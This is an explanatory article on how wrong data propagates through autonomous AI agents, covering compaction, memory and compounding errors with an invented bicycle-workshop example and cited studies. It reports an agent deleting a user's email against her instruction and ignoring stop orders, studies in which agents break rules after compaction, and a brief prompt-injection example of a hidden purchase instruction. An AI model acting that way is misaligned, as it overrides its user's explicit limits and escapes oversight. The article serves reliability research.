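# How data errors spread through autonomous AI agents, and how they are caught

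## The agent and its three sources of data

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model takes in text and writes out an action, such as a web search or a payment. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which writes the next action, and the loop repeats until the agent stops. People use agents to repair software, answer customers, search the literature and buy supplies. An agent counts as autonomous when it acts without a person approving each step.

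An autonomous agent acts on data that it often cannot check independently. The agent wrote some of this data itself, minutes or months earlier. Some comes from services that supply prices, rates or results, and some from web pages. The agent can act on a wrong value, record it and pass it to other programs. Such errors can arise without an attacker, from a mistake in a summary, a change of units or an outdated web page left online.

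### The agent loop

In an invented example, a small German workshop builds bicycle wheels and leaves an agent to buy its bearings. When fewer than 400 bearings for 8 mm axles remain, the owner wants the agent to order enough to bring the stock back to 1,000. The agent must buy from the cheaper of two suppliers, one German and one American, and ask the owner before spending more than €2,000 on an order. The agent keeps its own stock notes in a file, reads the exchange rate from a data feed, and looks up prices and part numbers on the suppliers' web pages.

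On a Monday morning the loop runs like this:

1. The owner's instructions set the goal.
2. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, puts together the context, which is the text the model can see when it produces its next output. The context holds the goal, the developer's general instructions and a description of each tool the agent may use.
3. The model produces output. Here the output is a tool call: a request, in a fixed format, to read the file of stock notes.
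4. The harness makes the call. The model never touches the file itself.
5. The result comes back: 300 bearings.
6. The harness adds this result to the end of the context and sends the whole text to the model again.
7. The model produces the next action, a call to the exchange-rate feed, and the cycle repeats from step 4.

The feed returns a rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro. The American page lists the bearing at $2.20 and the German page at €2.10. Since 2.20 / 1.10 = 2.00, the American bearing costs €2.00 and is cheaper. The agent orders 700 of them for €1,400, records the order in its notes and writes the owner a short message. That message contains no tool call, so the loop ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes it for Claude Code.

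*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) explains that calls to a model are independent of one another, so the context has to carry the history from each call to the next. Apart from its training, the model has only the context to work from. In Codex, each new prompt within a task begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which Bolin says is meant to save computation. A wrong number that enters at the second step is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth. It may be dropped when the text approaches the context window, the limit of what the model can take in. The harness then replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote that version as a summary. A wrong number can survive in the summary without the surrounding text that would have exposed it.

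Normally the model's own output ends the loop. Developers who build on Claude Code's loop can also cap the number of rounds or the money spent. These caps don't track mistakes, and according to Anthropic, neither applies by default.

### Who produced the value

How the agent can check a value depends much more on who produced it than on which tool fetched it. The agent might read the stock notes and a supplier's catalog with the same file-reading tool, but it can test them in quite different ways.

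The agent's own output includes its earlier reasoning and tool calls, the summaries from compaction, and its memory, which is text or records that it stores outside the model and reads again in later steps or tasks. Anthropic describes memory as structured note-taking that lets an agent track its progress across sessions. An agent can redo a sum in its notes, compare one note with another, or go back to the message behind a note if that message still exists. However, an agent that tracks stock cannot look at the shelf. It can compare its stock figure with its list of deliveries, but if the list is missing a delivery, the wrong figure will still match.

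An oracle is a service that supplies outside facts to a program that cannot observe them itself. The term comes from blockchains, shared ledgers on which small programs hold and pay out money. These programs can read only the ledger, so they need an outside service to supply facts such as the price of a currency or the result of a match. The exchange-rate feed does the same job for the purchasing agent, which cannot observe currency trades directly. The agent can check that a reply arrived, that it is a number, that its time stamp is recent and that it is close to yesterday's figure. It can also query a second feed, but this helps only if the two feeds use different sources.

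The third source is the web. A web page presents its figures with a company name, a date and some fine print, whereas a feed may return only a number. The agent can read this context and search for other pages with the same figures. However, the agent cannot tell from the text whether the supplier still maintains the page, or whether the matching pages copied one another.

Each source has a ground truth, the correct value known independently of the agent, such as the count on the shelf, the rate at which banks are trading, or the width of the hole in the bearing. Engineers also use the phrase more loosely. In *Building effective agents*, Willison quotes Anthropic's advice that agents should gain "ground truth" from their environment at each step, for example from tool results. This is close to right for a coding agent that runs a test, because the test result is the fact in question. But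 a reply from an exchange-rate feed establishes only what the feed returned, which may differ from the actual rate.

### One wrong value by each route

Suppose first that the stock notes are wrong. The week before, the workshop had 30 bearings on the shelf and 270 on the way. The supplier wrote that the delivery was delayed until Friday, but the agent recorded it as cancelled when summarizing a long exchange. The bearings arrived on Friday. On Monday the shelf holds 300 but the notes still show 30, so the agent orders 970 instead of 700. The order costs €1,940, and the workshop ends up with 270 more bearings than it wanted.

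Now suppose the notes are right and the feed is wrong. Over the weekend the feed's operator switched from dollars per euro to euros per dollar, so the feed returns 0.91 where the agent expects 1.10. Both numbers look like plausible exchange rates. The agent divides $2.20 by 0.91, gets €2.42 for the American bearing, and buys from the German supplier at €2.10. The order costs €1,470, which is €70 too much. The loss is small, but the workshop will repeat it with every order for as long as the wrong rate makes the German bearing look cheaper.

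The third wrong value comes from the web. The American supplier has left a page from last year's catalog online, and the agent's search finds that page instead of the current one. The old page lists the same price, but its part number now belongs to a bearing for 10 mm axles. The agent orders the right quantity, 700 for €1,400, but the bearings don't fit.

The agent's subtraction, division and choice of the cheaper supplier were all correct given the wrong values it had. All three orders also stayed under €2,000, the amount at which the agent would have asked the owner.

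### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes the cause, the wrong value and the damage, all of which everyday speech calls errors. A failure is the event in which the service a user receives departs from correct service. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. In the third order, the forgotten catalog page is the fault, the wrong part number in the agent's context is the error, and the delivery of 700 useless bearings is the failure.

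An error does not always cause a failure. If the German bearing had cost €1.90, it would have been the cheaper one at either rate, and the inverted figure would have done no harm that day. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent until something signals its presence. When one component delivers a wrong result, they count that failure as a fault for the component that receives it. The feed's failure is therefore a fault for the agent, and the agent's wrong order is a fault for whoever plans the week's wheel building.

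*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to language-model agents and points out where it fits poorly. A conventional integrity check confirms that nothing has altered a stored item since it was saved. That is not enough for an agent's memory, because a note can be exactly as the agent saved it and still be false. Its truth depends on its origin and its meaning. The stock file with its figure of 30, for example, would pass any integrity check.

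A hallucination is a statement that a model produces without support from its input or from fact. The word "cancelled" in the stock notes is one, since nothing in the supplier's message supported it. Wang and colleagues distinguish between fabrication, where the agent asserts something it never observed, and cases where the agent misreads something in its input. "Cancelled" would belong to the second category. The inverted exchange rate is not a hallucination under either scheme, because the agent repeats its input faithfully when it writes that a euro buys 0.91 dollars.

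The exchange rate is instead a case of non-standard output, which breaks the format, unit or convention that the next step expects. Programs guard against some of this with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a reply must contain and the type of each. But a schema can leave the unit unchecked. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside tools, gives the example of a weather service whose schema requires the temperature to be a number. The word "celsius" appears only in the accompanying description, which is meant for people and models to read, so a server that sent 72 in Fahrenheit would pass the check.

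### Data errors and prompt injection

Prompt injection, in which someone plants text to give the agent orders, uses some of the same routes. The American supplier's page might, for instance, contain a hidden instruction for any AI reader to buy 5,000 bearings at once. This can work because the model receives instructions and data in the same form, as text in one context. Wang and colleagues describe prompt injection as crossing a boundary between data that informs a decision and authority that permits an effect. They name three paths it can take: retrieved content, memory that persists across sessions, and the tools themselves. The old catalog page doesn't cross that boundary, because it only supplies wrong data for a decision.

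Defenses against attacks can therefore miss honest mistakes. A filter that searches web pages for hidden commands will not flag a part number. The owner's spending limit would catch the €10,000 order for 5,000 bearings, but it let all three honest mistakes through.

In an intermediate case, a rival could plant a false price without any command. Avižienis and colleagues would class this as a malicious fault, while mistakes and bad decisions cause nonmalicious ones. The planted price would still spread through the agent just as a typing mistake would, and comparison with an independent source can expose either. However, a rival may also tamper with the second source.

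### Why the agent carries on

Before agents, the workshop might have used a short script to do the same buying. Suppose the feed sends the rate as "1,10", with a German decimal comma. A script that expects a decimal point cannot read this as a number. Unless the programmer provided for the case, the script halts without placing an order, and someone has to find out why. Engineers sometimes want this behavior. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting. Like the agent, the script would accept an incorrect rate of 0.91, but it halts on much of the data that arrives in the wrong format.

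A language model accepts any text as input and always outputs more text, so it doesn't stop when data is in the wrong format. This helps with the comma, because the model can read "1,10" as intended, but it can cause errors when the reply contains no rate. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes "soft failures", in which a service returns the web's standard success code, 200 OK, with a text such as "Service under maintenance", and an agent mistakes that text for the answer.

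The software around the model is also designed to keep the agent going after an error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) explains that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in its history, and the model's next output determines what happens. Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, a guide for programmers who build such tools, treats a tool error as "a turn in the conversation". For example, when a lookup finds no book under the title the model supplied, the model reads the message and tries a better title. Even a crash inside the tool comes back as a result, flagged as an error, with only a notice that the call failed. Programmers can instead make the call fail outside the model's view, but the guide reserves this for requests that no retry could fix.

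One reason for the design is that it lets the model correct its own mistakes. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted change to the standard, describes a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. The reason for the rejection never reached the model's context, so the model kept sending the same bad date. With the reason in its context, the model can change the date and finish the booking without a person's help.

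All of this depends on someone having marked the failure as a failure. If a tool returns its error message as ordinary text, the flag stays off and the message looks like the answer, which is why the Model Context Protocol tells programmers never to do this. A wrong value in the right format also raises no flag. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with replies that have the right format and a status code reporting success, but a wrong number. The agent may then accept the faulty data as valid on first contact and build its answer on it, which Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) call "silent ingestion" in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. The result may be a silent failure, one whose warning signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on.

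Suppose the exchange-rate feed returns "Service under maintenance". The model may call the feed again or tell the owner that it has no rate, and either would be sound. But it may also use last week's rate from its notes, or a rate that was common in its training text. Any order that follows will look equally well formed, because the order form has a field for the quantity but none for the source of the rate. The agent then records the purchase in its stock notes, which it reads first the following Monday.

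## How mistakes build up within one task

The workshop's agent needed only a handful of model calls to order bearings. An agent that repairs software may make hundreds, each using the results of earlier ones. The outcome depends on how often the model makes a mistake at a step, and on whether later steps correct that mistake or it makes further mistakes more likely.

### The compounding formula

In the simplest model, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes two steps correctly with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. To find the task length H at which the chance of success has fallen to s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides:

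H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step and even odds of success, H = ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at a 90% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that single-question tests understate progress. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score, but it lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long. The last column shows, however, that an owner who wants nine tasks in ten to succeed can trust a 99% agent with only about ten steps.

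An agent that corrects its own errors can complete longer tasks. If it errs at 1% of its steps but catches nine in ten of these errors and fully repairs them before they do harm, the share of steps that leave a lasting error is 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001, or 0.1%. Its even-odds length then rises from 69 steps to 693. If it catches only half of its errors, the length doubles to about 138.

### The argument that errors must compound

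In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same algebra to argue against language models in general, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls toward zero as n grows. LeCun argued that training could make e smaller but could not eliminate the problem.

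Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. LeCun had conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

An agent can return to a correct answer after making a mistake. For example, a coding agent might write a faulty line, run a test, read the error message and fix the line.

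At the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more tasks error-free than the formula for independent errors predicts, but the remaining tasks contain more errors. Suppose that 1% of all steps go wrong and that every task takes 100 steps. If the errors are independent, about 37% of tasks contain no error. If the same number of errors all fall within one task in ten, 90% of tasks contain none, and the others average ten errors each.

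### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence in September 2025. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and reported the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from an error in carrying out the steps.

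In the first experiment, models from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, answered without writing out any reasoning. They had 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost perfectly when they did either alone, so the difficulty was in doing both while keeping the total up to date.

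The researchers also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An old mistake therefore did not count again, yet accuracy still fell as the runs went on. The cause could have been the text getting longer or the mistakes in it.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong. This further drop is due to self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes. It also affected three larger models,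 each with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B), which were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns but got worse as the share of wrong answers increased.

The proposed explanation for self-conditioning is that models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums most likely continues with another wrong sum. Self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it cannot affect the chance of a perfect run. It matters for agents that could still recover from a mistake, because it makes new errors more likely when they need to repair the old one.

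"Thinking" models did not show the effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, trains these models to write out their reasoning before each answer. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not have this benefit. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models did not need to in this task, because all the words and numbers were still in the context. An agent whose context holds only a summary of its earlier work may not be able to start again from the original data.

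Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. These results are for 2025 models on one artificial task.

To study more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on WebShop, a simulated store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They acknowledge that deciding which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective. In July 2026, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* provided better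 controlled evidence by varying the correctness of a model's earlier answers within a long text. More errors early in the text led to more errors later, and greater length separately worsened performance.

Planted errors may affect a model differently from its own errors. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested whether models repeat a game move after seeing it fail. If the model would never have chosen the move, adding the failed attempt to the record made the model more likely to play it. When the move was a mistake the model was likely to make itself, keeping the failed attempt in the record led to fewer repeats than deleting it, though there were still many.

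### Self-checks, votes and shorter histories

Sinha and colleagues tried three remedies that require no retraining. The first was to tell the model to check its previous total at every turn and recalculate if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models early on, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

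Majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used, helped Gemma3 12B only slightly, and less than step-by-step reasoning that used the same amount of text.

Deleting old turns worked better. The fewer recent turns the same model had in its context, the longer it kept the sum right. But a running sum suits this remedy unusually well, because the latest total contains all the information needed from earlier turns.

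On other tasks, a shorter history hurt performance. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on tasks such as tracking several account balances and making successive edits to a string. Each doubling of the task length cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with a shortened one. According to Mittal, shortening the history removes earlier reasoning that the model still relies on.

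Pai and Xian (2026) found something similar in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, use 196 tool calls to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short fingerprint. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call without changing a digit. Its success rate collapsed when its earlier reasoning was missing from its context.

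With that reasoning in place, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer on one provider's servers were correct, or 62%. Under the simple formula, an accuracy of 99% per call would give only 14%, so the model's accuracy in these runs was closer to 99.75% per call. That figure overstates the model's reliability, because it leaves out another 71 runs on the same servers that never produced an answer, some of them aborted development runs. In the runs that gave a wrong answer, the tools calculated correctly, but the model had given them a wrong number, which made every later result wrong too.

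### A wrong value carried forward

A wrong number can spoil a run even if the model makes no further mistake. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) examined this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, with thinking switched off. The model processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it wrote how many it had processed so far, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. Its earlier answers stayed in its context.

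These jobs failed at very different rates. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 records, the count was never wrong. Errors in copying the code or adding the numbers stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% of steps. Errors about duplicates rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because checking for duplicates then depended on codes from much further back. The formula requires a single accuracy figure per step, which would average over these differences.

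Serval then placed a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count was now wrong in all 20 runs, while the sums were about as accurate as before. Adding a list of the codes already seen reduced errors about duplicates, but it also made the count wrong in every run. Developers often add retrieved documents or reminders to an agent's context to improve its work, and these results suggest that they should also test whether the additions disturb the values the agent is tracking.

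In a second experiment, Serval removed the extra text, and shortly after step 100 the program changed the count in the model's latest answer so that it was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number, and its count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. This differs from self-conditioning because the model added one correctly each time. The purchasing agent likewise subtracted correctly from a stock figure of 30 that should have been 300.

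An accurate reminder fixed the count. When the program stated the last valid count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the true number within two steps. Serval also tested the reminder against the irrelevant text, in runs of 200 steps:

| Text added before each record | Runs with a wrong count |
| --- | --- |
| Irrelevant text only | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and neutral filler as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
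| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 of 20 |

A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the true count, four returned and later went wrong again, and four stayed correct to the end. One recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge.

The program could give these reminders because it knew the true count. For a simple count, a developer can do the same by having ordinary code keep track. A reminder of how many bearings are on a shelf would be only as accurate as the record it came from. Serval tested one small model on one kind of task, and letting the model think might change the result.

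### Consistency in current models

Newer models make fewer mistakes on single questions, but they are still not fully consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, the same five answered all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, for 85.8% of families.

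Small differences between models on single answers became large ones when answers had to be consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on consistent answers (63.0% against 92.4%).

These results also show that errors were far from independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra had failed each of the 16 tries independently at its average error rate of 2.2%, it would have been perfect on 0.978^16, or about 70%, of the families. It was actually perfect on 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model missed on all six recorded tries, so asking again would not have helped. The other half came from questions that the model sometimes got right. However, failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others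 in the family.

More thinking mainly improved consistency. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was consistent on 35.3% of families at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. None of these percentages can be used as p in the formula for a working agent, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed and gave the models no tools. They also found that 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only families, the nine best models were consistent 83% to 97% of the time.

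There is less evidence for current models on tasks whose steps depend on each other. *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) had models write code for simulated 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both run in Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex, so the harness matters as well as the model. Each step may also be harder in long scenes, in which case compounding errors explain only part of the decline.

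### How often agents correct themselves

The formula also depends on the share of errors that agents repair. In *When to Intervene?* (October 2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents operating websites and desktop programs. Most of the runs used models from 2025. The agents recovered without help from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. In one run, an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed a step later and returned to the airline's page. Half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took at most two steps, and half of those on web tasks took at most three.

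On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. For an agent that errs at 1% of its steps, those recovery rates would raise the task length at which it has an even chance of success from 69 steps to about 127 and 203, respectively. These estimates are rough because not every error causes a task to fail. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from all their errors, 18% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none, so partial recovery brought no benefit.

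Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it can observe. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents overlook their own mistakes but recover because their surroundings give them rich feedback. Agents that operate a computer through its screen notice their mistakes more often but stay stuck without such feedback.

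Recovery is much rarer when a mistake produces no error message. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that changed stored data, made by agents in simulated phone, banking and other services. Enabling roaming on the wrong phone line, for example, returned a success message. In November 2026 the researchers had 12 models continue from just after such errors, usually with another model's history in the context. Without help, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the errors it faced, and in 16% of cases it both corrected the error and finished the task. Telling it that an earlier action had been wrong did not improve either figure much, but giving it a repair plan raised them to 43% and 27%. Some of the errors were impossible to fix, and for many others the researchers did not know whether a fix existed.

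Agents sometimes completed a task without fixing the original error. Dokme and colleagues ran only the open models on AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps. Agents completed the task in 84 of these runs, but in 40 of those 84 the original error was still there at the end, and in some of the 40 the user had paid twice.

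## Errors kept in memory or fed back into training

When an agent starts a new task with a fresh context, mistakes that existed only in the old context are gone, but those it saved to memory return. The model then reads a saved mistake as an ordinary note, without the exchange that produced it, and may write further notes that rely on it. Mistakes can also return and lead to new ones, though more slowly, when developers train a new model on text that earlier models wrote.

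### The path of a wrong record

The workshop's agent once recorded a delayed delivery as cancelled. Suppose that the owner later corrects the stock figure, but nobody corrects the note about the supplier. The mistake can then spread as follows:

1. The agent writes the note: "Supplier cancelled delivery of 270 bearings."
2. At the end of the month the agent condenses its notes into a few rules. One of them is: "This supplier cancels deliveries, so order 20% extra."
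3. When stock next runs low, the agent searches its memory for entries about the supplier and retrieves the rule.
4. The agent follows the rule and orders 840 bearings instead of 700.
5. After several such orders, the agent condenses its purchase log. It infers from the log that this supplier requires a safety margin, and writes the rule again.

By the fifth step the rule no longer depends on the original note. Even if the owner deletes the note and the first version of the rule, the agent can still arrive at the rule again by reading the log.

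The note about the cancellation is a wrong memory, because it was never true. A stale memory was true once, like last year's part number for the 8 mm bearing. A misapplied memory is still true but is used in the wrong situation, as when an agent applies a supplier's two-week delivery time for bearings to an order for spokes. Comparing a note with its source catches a wrong memory but not a stale or misapplied one, because those match their sources.

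Stale memories can do harm even when they all record successes. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten earlier successful runs to consult before each of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household. These runs used an outdated command format.

| Memory supplied | Success, Qwen2.5-14B | Success, Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.4% | 87.3% |
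| Old runs, unchanged | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Old runs, cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Old runs with updated commands | 82.1% | 88.1% |

Updating the commands changed only 19 of 877 lines. Cutting the text from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000 barely helped the smaller model, so length was not its main problem. The old runs also lowered the success rate of a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, from 78.4% to 59.7%. The repair was easy here because the researchers had an exact list of old commands and their replacements. Their program leaves any command not on the list unchanged.

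### A rule lost in compression

A record can also go wrong by leaving something out. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an agent had deleted her email, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent ran on her Mac mini under OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. Yue wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting messages in bulk. Her screenshots show that she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

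Yue said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortened the history and dropped her instruction. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of messages.

Her explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. In a later reply quoted by Windows Central, Yue said she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one, and that she had not worked out that part. A lost instruction also does not explain why the deletions continued after she ordered the agent to stop.

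Experiments have since shown that compaction can have this effect. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on gpt-oss-120b review an inbox under nearly the same instruction as Yue's. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compressed it, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterward it deleted email without approval in 30.

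Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Unapproved deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, so agents still sometimes violated the instruction when it was visible to them.

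In a wider test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations. The compaction methods kept 17% of them on average, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept up to 98% in one kind of conversation and 6.7% in another. Instructions survived more often when they came late or the conversation was short.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on company rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. No model broke a rule with the full history in view. After the history was compacted, the models broke a rule in 30% of runs on average, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When given no rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of runs. Across 405 compacted histories, some of which included deliberate tampering, agents never broke a rule that was still in the history, but they broke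 38% of the rules that were missing from it.

To show that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, GLM-5.1 never broke it. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, although each figure rests on only 15 runs.

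Both studies found that keeping rules separate from the summary helps. Chen had the harness insert the rule again after every compaction, which brought violations back to zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing instruction into a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions. In Chen's tests, compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, the developer's general instructions, because the harness preserves that text, but rules in memory entries were not safe. After Yue's deletions, the agent wrote in its apology that it had saved the approval rule to memory, so that rule may not be safe either.

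### Agents repeat what they find in memory

Many agents store finished tasks as examples and retrieve the most similar ones when a new task arrives. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on a network of connected devices.

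Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more the agent's new output resembled the old output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the old output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may store the result as a further example. The effect resembles self-conditioning, except that the mistakes come from earlier tasks.

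When an agent's new mistake resembles a stored one, the stored mistake may have caused it, or both tasks may be hard. To separate these explanations, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced the path stored in each with the correct one. The agent did better from the start, which shows that mistakes in the stored paths had worsened its performance. The gap between the two runs widened over time when the agent stored all its results, and also when a language model decided which ones to store. It closed when the agent stored only results close to the correct path. After about 2,000 tasks, this agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones.

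The final success rates show how much the choice of what to store matters:

| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the ground truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

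Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though for network attacks the difference was tiny. The last row represents a careful human reviewer, whom the researchers simulated by comparing each result with the known answer. An agent in real use would not have that answer.

Deleting old records was riskier than declining to store new ones. One method deleted a record after at least five uses if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. When task results were checked against the ground truth, deletion raised the success rate by 3.8 points for hospital records, 0.9 for driving and 4.3 for network attacks. When a language model evaluated the results instead, deletion raised the rate by 0.7 points for hospital records but lowered it by 3.0 for driving and 7.6 for network attacks. The model sometimes evaluated results incorrectly, which caused useful records to be deleted. It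 also selected which records to store, so its errors affected both storage and deletion.

Some of the records this method removed were correct but misapplied. They came from tasks that looked similar to the new one but called for a different output. Xiong and colleagues attribute part of the gain from deletion to removing these records. A simpler method, which deleted rarely retrieved records, cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering its success rate.

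### How a deleted rule can return

The stored examples in these tests were records of what the agent had done. Many agents also store rules, summaries or skills that they infer from such records, because a short rule is easier to find and apply than a long history. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) examines what happens when an inferred rule is wrong.

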